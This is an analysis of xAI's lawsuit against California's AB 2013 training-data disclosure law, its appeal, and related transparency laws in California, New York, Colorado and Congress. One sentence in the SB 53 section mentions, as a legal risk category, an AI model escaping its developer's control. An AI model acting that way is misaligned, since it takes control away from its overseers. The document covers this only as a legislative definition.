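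Lawyers have given those companies somewhat different advice. McConihe and Cohen (2026) write that any organization that fine-tunes or retrains a system must comply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026* says the law also applies "in some cases" to businesses that deploy one.

A bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website unchanged seems to be exempt, because it has neither built nor substantially modified the system. If the bank fine-tunes the chatbot on its own customer letters, the law probably applies, but the text does not make clear whether the bank must describe only the letters or also the original developer's data.

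### On its face or only as applied to xAI

Judge Bernal treated the vagueness claim as limited to xAI's own situation, although the motion also attacked AB 2013 on its face.

Plaintiffs often bring facial and as-applied challenges together. When the technology trade group NetChoice sued over another California law, SB 976, it brought facial vagueness and free speech claims along with as-applied claims for five of its members, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024).

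A facial challenge could strike down the law for everyone, so the bank's problem would be relevant to it, while an as-applied challenge could protect only xAI. xAI's speech and takings claims are as-applied. If the judge was right that its vagueness claim is too, nothing in the motion could invalidate AB 2013 as a whole.

xAI had good reason to limit its speech claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court clarified that a court must examine the full range of a law's applications before blocking it on its face under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit then faulted an earlier injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code for lacking that analysis, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recounts.

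A facial vagueness claim would also have been difficult. The Ninth Circuit allows such claims against laws that clearly affect speech, but uncertainty in unusual cases is not enough to win one. In *California Teachers Association v. State Board of Education* (2001), it upheld a ballot measure that required teachers to teach "overwhelmingly" in English and let parents sue those who refused. Teachers knew what the measure required most of the time, even if they could not be sure about every remark to a pupil.

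California could say the same of AB 2013, since a company that trains its own chatbot clearly has to publish a summary. But adapted systems are common, because many more companies adapt models than build them from scratch. The judge's mistake probably hurt xAI most on this point. It mattered less on how detailed the summary must be, a question that xAI faces itself and could raise in either kind of challenge.

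### A more precise version

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) answers several of the questions that xAI has asked about AB 2013:

| | AB 2013 | European template |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "dataset" | Not defined | A single, pre-packaged collection of data |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, in general ranges | One of three bands for each type; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
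| Websites | "Sources or owners" | The top 10 percent of domain names, by amount of content |
| Modified models | Not stated | Only the data used for the modification, plus the original model's name |
| Further information | "Not limited to" the twelve topics | Optional |

The template also requires developers to name each large public dataset they used, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of the public datasets of its type, such as text or images, that the developer used. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Two engineers applying these rules to the same data would produce much the same list, which seems unlikely under AB 2013.

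Precise instructions make omissions easy to spot, even though they don't guarantee compliance. In Europe, xAI gave categories of websites instead of the required list of domain names, and anyone can see that the list is missing. But nobody can say for certain whether xAI breaks California's law by telling Californians that it uses "publicly available" internet data.

More precision would not necessarily expose more secrets, because the template also specifies what developers can leave out. If xAI licensed its legal briefs from the rightsholders, it would only have to say that it has licenses covering text. If it bought the briefs from a data broker, it would have to name the collection only if the use of that collection was publicly known. Otherwise, it could describe the collection in general terms. The European Commission also does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and says it wants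 to keep confidential how developers curate their data.

Websites are the exception, because a list of domain names could show competitors where xAI finds most of its online material. The company could point to a particular line that would reveal a particular source, a detail its takings claim has lacked. California could reply that the sites are public and their owners can often see which crawlers visit them, but no single owner sees the whole list.

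If California copied the European template, it would probably defeat most of the vagueness claim but strengthen xAI's trade-secret argument. It could avoid much of that risk by leaving out the domain names, although they would be among the most useful facts for artists and authors trying to find out whether a developer used their work.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

In January 2026, Goodwin reported that the state had offered no guidance on how much detail the law requires, and Sokhansanj wrote that California had not yet enforced it. As far as is known, Bonta's office has issued no guidance since then, and the state has neither enforced AB 2013 nor objected to any summary a developer has posted.

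Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, so the state may still be preparing to act. District attorneys and some city attorneys, as well as Bonta, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Informal reassurance from Bonta's office might not be enough for a cautious developer, and the number of possible enforcers makes xAI's worry about arbitrary enforcement more plausible.

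Judge Bernal will also wait longer for the evidence he wanted, because he has paused the case in his court during the appeal. For now, the parties are not gathering evidence on what "dataset" means in the industry or what legislators meant by "development".

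## What the appeals court has been asked to decide

xAI's appeal, No. 26-1591, concerns temporary relief and not the final fate of AB 2013. The company wants the Ninth Circuit to overturn Judge Bernal's refusal to block enforcement while the lawsuit continues. If xAI loses, it can still try to prove at trial that the law is unconstitutional. If it wins, California can still try to prove the opposite. The court had not published a decision as of November 28, 2026, according to Popular AI.

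xAI has pressed all three of its claims on appeal: compelled speech, trade secrets and vagueness. It needs only one of them to get some relief, so California has to defend the ruling on all three. Nobody has asked the court whether the limited summary that xAI posted in December 2025 satisfies the law, because the state has not tried to enforce it. The company has also changed its name to SpaceXAI, as Transformer notes, but the case keeps the old one.

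### The timetable and the pause in the trial court

xAI appealed on March 17, thirteen days after the order. It filed its opening brief in mid-May, California responded on July 15, and xAI replied on September 4. In appeals over preliminary injunctions, the Ninth Circuit's rules normally give each side 28 days for its main brief, but here each side took about two months. That slightly weakens xAI's claim that it needs urgent help. On the other hand, the company had already posted a summary that it considered harmless, and it had less reason to hurry as long as the state did not object.

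Judge Bernal paused the lawsuit, but the law remains in effect, so developers still have to publish their summaries. A pause makes sense because the Ninth Circuit may change the legal test, which determines what evidence the parties need. For instance, under the lenient Zauderer test, evidence of how much work a summary takes would matter a great deal.

An appeals court can also block a law while it considers an appeal. The Ninth Circuit did this in November 2025 with one of California's two climate disclosure laws, but it has not done so with AB 2013.

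### How much the appeals court defers to the judge

The Ninth Circuit reviews the denial of a preliminary injunction for "abuse of discretion". A judge who applies the wrong legal rule has automatically abused his discretion. Under *United States v. Hinkson* (2009), the court first decides, without deferring to the judge, whether he chose the right rule. If he did, the court overturns his application of it only if the result was illogical, implausible or without support in the record.

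Judge Bernal's conclusions therefore do not all get the same protection:

| Judge Bernal's conclusion | Deference on appeal |
|---|---|
| The summaries are probably commercial speech | Little or none, because this is mostly a question of law |
| Central Hudson is the right test, not Zauderer | None |
| A list of topics can be clear enough even if it is incomplete | None |
| xAI did not identify a specific trade secret | Considerable, if he applied the right standard |
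| The evidence does not yet show whether AB 2013 demands too much | None on who has to prove it, more on what the evidence shows |

xAI has its best chance on the issue in the last row. If the judge made xAI prove something that California should have had to prove, he made a legal error, and the appeals court does not have to defer to him on that question.

xAI may also get a closer look at the facts than most appellants do. In *Daily Herald v. Munro* (1988), a case about exit polls, the Ninth Circuit explained that it examines the facts independently when a trial judge has upheld a restriction on speech. But a second look at the evidence will not help much if the problem is that xAI submitted too little of it. The summary of Grok 4.5's training data that xAI published for Europeans in the summer of 2026 came too late for Judge Bernal's record, as did any experience of how customers have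 used the California summaries since March.

A legal error does not guarantee that xAI wins, because the appeals court can uphold a ruling for any reason that the record supports.

### The argument on November 18

Johnnie Rawlinson, Danielle Forrest and a Judge Smith heard the case in Pasadena. It is unclear whether this was Milan Smith or N. Randy Smith, who are both Ninth Circuit judges. It could matter because Milan Smith wrote *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the 2024 decision that blocked California's reporting rules on hate speech and disinformation.

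Rawlinson asked whether people might reasonably want to know what goes into an AI model. The question concerns California's interest in the law, which xAI dismissed as "consumer curiosity" in its opening brief, according to MLex. That interest could carry more weight if the wish to know is reasonable.

Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. She could have been asking about either of two limits, the first being the limit on compelling commercial speech. In the July brief quoted by MLex, California defends AB 2013 as a source of facts that help people choose a model, which suggests that the state cannot demand facts irrelevant to that choice. That restricts the state only loosely, because almost anything about a company could affect somebody's choice.

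The other limit is in the statute, whose list of topics is open-ended. California could give a much firmer answer here by promising to demand nothing beyond the twelve listed topics, similar to how Oregon's lawyer reassured the court in the drug price case.

The two questions suggest Rawlinson was testing xAI's case and Forrest the state's. Two votes are enough to decide the appeal, but the questions are weak evidence of how either judge will vote, since judges often press the side they expect to support.

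### Affirming for lack of evidence

The narrowest result would be for the panel to agree with Judge Bernal that xAI has not provided enough evidence. AB 2013 would remain in force, and xAI would return to the trial court, where it could build a stronger record and ask for an injunction again.

This approach suits the trade secret claim better than the speech claim, on which California has the burden of proof. The panel could avoid that problem by finding that AB 2013 probably passes the Central Hudson test on the existing record. A different panel did something similar on November 9, when it let California enforce part of its climate disclosure program. Such a finding on AB 2013 would be better for the state than Judge Bernal's ruling, which left open whether the law passes.

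A short unpublished ruling from the panel would settle the appeal but would not bind later panels or other trial judges. The wider interest in the case makes a published opinion more likely, though the judges could prefer to wait for a fuller record before saying much about AI.

### Affirming under the Zauderer test

The panel could instead hold that Judge Bernal should have used the lenient test for factual disclosures. The Knight Institute makes a version of this argument, saying that xAI has not shown a violation under a lenient test and that the law "does not appear to impose an undue burden". This version suits a preliminary appeal because the panel could accept it without ruling out that a developer could someday prove such a burden.

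xAI would be in a much worse position than if it lost for lack of evidence, because it could not easily reopen the question at trial. In *Ranchers Cattlemen v. USDA* (2007), a dispute over imports of Canadian cattle, the Ninth Circuit said that its conclusions on pure issues of law are binding even at this preliminary stage. Judge Bernal would therefore have to apply Zauderer, and xAI could win on free speech only by showing that AB 2013 fails even that test.

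xAI's other two claims would survive. If the company could prove that a summary would expose a valuable secret, the trade secret claim would be its best remaining argument.

### Sending the case back under another test

The panel could also find a legal error but leave Judge Bernal to work out the consequences. The most likely such error is that he chose the right test but put the burden on the wrong side. He would then have to decide again whether to grant an injunction, this time asking whether California has justified AB 2013.

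This would be a partial victory for xAI. The company would not get its injunction immediately, and the law would remain enforceable unless the panel ruled otherwise. But California would have to do more than point out the weaknesses in xAI's evidence. It might present a hospital administrator who has used a summary to choose a system, or an expert who can explain why all twelve topics matter. xAI could also address the weaknesses in its own record, if the judge allowed new evidence.

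The panel is less likely to send the case back with instructions to apply strict scrutiny, because it would first have to hold that the summaries are not commercial speech. That would be hard to reconcile with the Oregon decision, and a three-judge panel must follow an earlier published decision of the court unless a higher authority has clearly undermined it. The panel could try to distinguish the Oregon case, perhaps because AB 2013 makes developers address the public directly. But Judge Bernal would then have little left to consider, since the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

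### Reversing

xAI would most like the panel to reverse and order an injunction. The panel would then have to be satisfied that xAI meets all the requirements for one, including irreparable harm, which would be easiest to show on the speech claim.

Even then, an injunction would probably cover less than the statewide relief xAI requested in January. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An order that protects only xAI would give it complete relief. OpenAI and Google would still have to comply with AB 2013, although they could bring their own lawsuits and rely on the Ninth Circuit's opinion.

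The second gap is that xAI asked for an order against Bonta and his employees, agents and successors in office, but did not name the district attorneys and city attorneys who can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The attorney general supervises California's district attorneys, so xAI could argue that the order covers them too, but it might have to go back to court to establish this.

Relying on a preliminary injunction also carries some risk, because if xAI took down its summary and then lost at trial, California might seek penalties for the period when the injunction was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether a state can do this, and the Court has never settled the question.

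The panel could also block only part of AB 2013, as the court did with California's climate disclosure rules (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). But blocking only the two topics on which developers must explain their purposes would do little to protect xAI's secrets, because xAI most fears disclosing its data sources.

If the appeals court reverses on the free speech claim, the case could end without a trial, even though the ruling would only be preliminary. After the Ninth Circuit found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that certain reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional, California settled and agreed not to enforce them.

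### Which outcome is most likely

California probably has the better chance of winning the appeal, though forecasts are unreliable here, partly because First Amendment doctrine is becoming less predictable, as Lawfare observes. The state can win under either commercial speech test, the Oregon decision favors it on both speech and trade secrets, and xAI cannot add evidence on appeal. Even if xAI wins on the burden of proof, the court could easily order a new hearing instead of an injunction.

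xAI's own brief to the Supreme Court in the Oregon case supports this view. There xAI called the Ninth Circuit's version of intermediate scrutiny "watered-down" and said that its takings analysis "makes things worse". A company that expected to win easily under those precedents would have less reason to ask the justices to discard them.

### When a decision might come

CAIDP expected an opinion by the end of 2026, which now looks optimistic. The Ninth Circuit has no deadline and says most cases take three months to a year after argument. It took ten months to decide the climate case.

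The panel might also wait for the Supreme Court to decide whether to hear the Oregon case. If the justices agree to hear it, the panel could hold xAI's appeal until it knows whether the Oregon decision is still good law. If it ruled sooner, it might have to decide the appeal twice, as the Ninth Circuit did in the case over Berkeley's cell phone warning.

Whoever loses will have 14 days to ask for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by a larger group of eleven judges. Of the two, only the larger group could overrule the Oregon decision, but the Ninth Circuit has already declined to rehear that case. The loser could also petition the Supreme Court, normally within 90 days.

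## What the ruling means for other AI transparency laws

Several other laws and bills would make AI developers publish information about their models, so lawyers have read Judge Bernal's order partly as a guide to how those measures would do in court. They agree that California won narrowly but disagree about how much the ruling should reassure other legislatures.

### How lawyers have read the ruling

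*When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, gives the most reassuring reading of the ruling. The firm stresses that the court was "not blessing the law's constitutionality", but advises companies to prepare their summaries now because the duty already applies and the lawsuit could run for years. It thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a developer can comply without obvious difficulty.

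Sokhansanj and Arnold are more worried. They think AI transparency laws "remain viable", but point out that Judge Bernal examined AB 2013 more closely than courts have traditionally examined disclosure rules for businesses. Until recently, courts usually applied the lenient Zauderer test when a state required a company to disclose plain facts. Under the judge's approach, a state may have to show that it required no more disclosure than it needed.

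The judge declined to apply Zauderer and used Central Hudson, so Sokhansanj and Arnold's caution is better founded than Jones Walker's reading. The two readings differ partly because Jones Walker writes that the judge applied Zauderer, which would make the ruling good news for almost any factual disclosure.

William Simpson, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, is more concerned about the appeal. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson (2026) warns that the appeal could set a precedent that "invalidates or, at the very least, defangs" transparency laws across the country. He considers these laws central to AI regulation now that political will for other kinds seems to be weakening.

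The threat to states outside the Ninth Circuit is less direct, because that court's opinions bind federal trial courts in only nine western states. New York and Colorado are in other circuits, whose judges could find the opinion persuasive or ignore it. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question nationally, and it may do so in the Oregon drug price case before xAI's case could reach it.

Jones Walker warns that if courts accepted xAI's narrow view of commercial disclosure, they would also cast doubt on rules in finance, environmental protection, and health and safety. That may make judges reluctant to accept it.

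### The argument that courts are too lenient

Other commentators think courts already give states too much leeway. Only xAI is known to have criticized the March order in detail on these grounds, but the argument is older. *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* to block the reports that California required on hate speech and disinformation.

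AEI objects to extending Zauderer beyond misleading advertisements. It notes that Justice Clarence Thomas has urged the Supreme Court to reconsider the test, mainly because he thinks it gives too little weight to free speech. By this reasoning, Judge Bernal was right not to use Zauderer. A critic could add that he should have applied strict scrutiny, since a developer hasn't misled anyone if it hasn't advertised. The Supreme Court has not reconsidered the test, and Jones Walker reports that it recently declined to do so in a case about tobacco warnings.

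AEI is also suspicious of the purpose of transparency laws. It quotes Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, who wrote that California was using transparency "as a weapon to pressure companies" to moderate content the state disliked. A critic could say something similar about AB 2013. Some supporters of the bill hoped the summaries would help expose bias, and a developer that has to publish its sources will think about how those sources look. Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute that tries to steer a model's answers, but a law can pressure developers without ordering them to change anything.

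This worry is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to the law in *X Corp.* than to AB 2013. That law required platforms to disclose how they handled specific, politically charged categories of speech, while AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where their data came from, whatever its politics. AEI accepts that states may require some factual disclosures, such as how a platform moderates obscenity and child pornography, which the First Amendment does not protect. Most training data is protected speech, so AEI might still object to AB 2013, but no developer is known to have dropped a dataset because of the law.

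Much of the criticism is also about precedent. Judge Carlos Bea's dissent in the Oregon case and the Washington Legal Foundation's hopes for a reversal both concern a decision that Judge Bernal had to follow. Someone who thinks that decision is wrong can still think he applied it correctly.

### Facts and judgments

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to start with the problem they want to solve and work out what information would help. They then suggest three principles for drafting the disclosure:

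- Ask for facts, not judgments.
- Where possible, connect the disclosure to an AI product and how the company developed it or how people use it, especially if that would help customers evaluate a model.
- Do not make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue, or make judgments based on it.

For example, a state could ask a developer whether it trained a model on newspaper articles, and the developer could check its records. If the state asked whether those newspapers were biased, the developer would first have to decide what unbiased coverage looks like.

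This advice was published in June 2026, and the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling in November fits it well. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but not their predictions about how climate change might affect their finances.

However, it is a fact that a platform has a particular written policy on threats, even though the policy itself is full of judgments. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line in *X Corp.* between a platform's existing policies and explanations written in the state's terms. So it also matters whether a company is handing over something it would have written anyway or writing an opinion because the state asked for one.

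Requiring companies to disclose facts can also create legal problems if experts dispute those facts, as they did in the glyphosate case. This matters more for laws about AI risk than for AB 2013, because a developer knows what data it used, but nobody knows how likely a model is to cause a disaster.

### Three other measures

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, has similar requirements. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules for "high-impact" models.

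The table compares their main disclosure duties with AB 2013 and with the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp.*

| Duty | Measure | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| State a new model's release date, languages and intended uses | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | SB 53, RAISE Act | Partly each |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | SB 53 | *X Corp.* |
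| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | SB 53 | *X Corp.* |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | SB 53, RAISE Act | AB 2013, but with a weaker link to customers |
| Disclose where training data comes from | Federal bill | AB 2013 |
| Disclose how models are trained | Federal bill | AB 2013, with more risk to trade secrets |
| Disclose whether the developer collects user data | Federal bill | AB 2013 |

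#### SB 53

The requirement to disclose basic facts about a new model is the easiest part of SB 53 to defend. These disclosures are at least as factual as any that AB 2013 requires, and a customer would need some of them to use the product.

The safety frameworks are harder to classify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published similar documents before the law required them, and xAI put its AB 2013 summary at the end of its own. To that extent, the state is asking for existing policies. But SB 53 also lists what a framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. A company that considers this kind of risk far-fetched still has to address it, which is closer to the problem in *X Corp.*

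The risk assessments are the most vulnerable to a challenge. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers must assess these risks in the state's terms, and experts disagree sharply about some of the risks. The summaries of internal risks go to a state office, not the public, but the Ninth Circuit blocked reports on harm to children in 2024 even though they were also confidential.

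California could answer that those reports concerned children's exposure to other people's speech, while SB 53 is mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It could also rely on the factual part of an assessment. If a developer tests a model on 100 virology questions, the number it answers correctly is a fact, but whether that score makes the model safe to release is a judgment. A legislature following Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice could require developers to disclose the tests and scores and let readers draw their own conclusions, though most readers would need help interpreting them.

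SB 53's risk assessments could be more likely than AB 2013's training data summaries to face strict scrutiny, but they would also have a better chance of surviving it. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, while helping people choose a chatbot probably is not. The state would still have to show that a less burdensome rule would not work.

SB 53 is also much safer from a claim that it takes trade secrets because, unlike AB 2013, it expressly lets developers redact them from what they publish. Developers who do so must explain the redaction as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

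#### The RAISE Act

The same division applies to New York's law, because its frameworks also combine a company's existing policies with subjects the state chose. The incident reports it requires are more factual. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that a safety incident has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. These reports help officials respond to danger more than they help customers choose a product, so Judge Bernal's reason for treating AB 2013 as commercial speech does not fit them well. But the Ninth Circuit's Judge Lucy Koh has suggested that factual reports to an agency should not normally face strict scrutiny.

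New York's federal courts follow the Second Circuit, whose precedents could support either side. The court blocked Vermont's milk labels, but in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied Zauderer to uphold a Vermont rule requiring labels on light bulbs that contain mercury. Vermont's goal was to protect health and the environment rather than to correct a misleading advertisement. New York could make a similar argument about dangerous AI, at least for the factual parts of its law.

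#### The federal bill

The federal bill is the closest of the three to AB 2013. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, developers would have to disclose where their training data comes from, how they train their models and whether they collect data from users. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reports that the bill would apply to companies making the largest models, so unlike AB 2013 it would not cover most start-ups.

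All three subjects are factual, but much would depend on the FTC's rules. "How models are trained" could mean a sentence about pre-training and fine-tuning, or the methods that developers guard most closely. The First Amendment applies to Congress as well as the states, so xAI could make much the same free speech argument. Its takings argument would be less likely to win an injunction, because companies can usually sue the federal government for compensation.

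### xAI's lawsuit in Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, five weeks after it lost its motion in California. The Colorado AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. xAI made six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. One argument was that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", as reported in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. This goes further than its main complaint about AB 2013, because xAI was accusing Colorado of making it change the model itself and not just describe it.

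The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that the department also attacked the law's disclosure duties as compelled speech. The department had a right to join because xAI had made an equal protection claim, and federal civil rights law lets the United States intervene in such cases if the attorney general certifies that they are important enough. xAI makes no such claim in California, which may partly explain why the department has stayed out of that case, although it could have filed an amicus brief without one.

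No judge has ruled on xAI's claims against Colorado. On April 27 the court approved an agreement to pause the case, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the Colorado AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The original act never took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the replacement drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could make some or all of its claims moot.

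The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), companies will have to tell people when they use automated technology that materially influences important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. If a decision goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language.

These notices are easier to defend than the old law's requirement that developers publish a statement on how they manage the risk of discrimination. If a bank tells an applicant that software helped it reject her loan, it is stating a fact about their transaction, which is closer to the core of commercial speech than a web page about training data.

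Colorado is still writing the detailed rules. It published a revised draft on October 6 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final version would not appear until shortly before the law takes effect. xAI will then have 28 days to request a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. It had done neither by mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket.

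The April order bars Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the new law over anything that happens until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Colorado agreed to this pause, whereas xAI has failed to get a court order blocking enforcement in California. The company's suit in Minnesota, summarized in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, concerns a ban on "nudification" tools rather than a disclosure requirement.

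### Could Congress override AB 2013?

Congress could end the dispute over AB 2013 by passing a valid federal law that overrides it. President Trump cannot do this alone, but he has pushed for it. His executive order of December 11, 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is how xAI describes AB 2013. The department's review was due by March 11, 2026, according to Axios.

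On March 20 the White House proposed that Congress override state restrictions on AI, and state lawmakers objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

The clearest threat to AB 2013 came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names AB 2013 as one of those laws and objects that it has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest companies.

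Trahan's office said the draft would instead "federalize" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, turning their main requirements into national standards that state attorneys general could help enforce. Roll Call reported that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. If the office is right about the effect, the draft would preserve laws that require companies to disclose their judgments about risk, but not AB 2013, which mostly requires them to disclose facts. The office's list of duties for frontier developers does not include a training data summary, so the public would get no replacement for the one AB 2013 requires.

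California might still have argued that AB 2013 survived because the draft would preserve state laws about offering AI models to the public, and AB 2013 applies only to systems that developers make publicly available. But AB 2013's summaries describe how developers built those systems, and a court would probably notice that one of the draft's two sponsors had listed AB 2013 by name.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a follow-up bill, the FRONTIER Act. Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that its preemption clause is narrower because critics had objected to the first version. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee. The clause should not affect AB 2013 if it reaches only rules on frontier safety, but if it still covers model development in general, California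 would have the same preemption problem as under the first version.

Unless Congress acts first, both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the next Congress want heavier regulation of AI, while the administration prefers light regulation and could veto their bills. Congress is therefore less likely to simply abolish AB 2013, though the law's supporters could still give it up in exchange for stricter federal rules on the largest developers.
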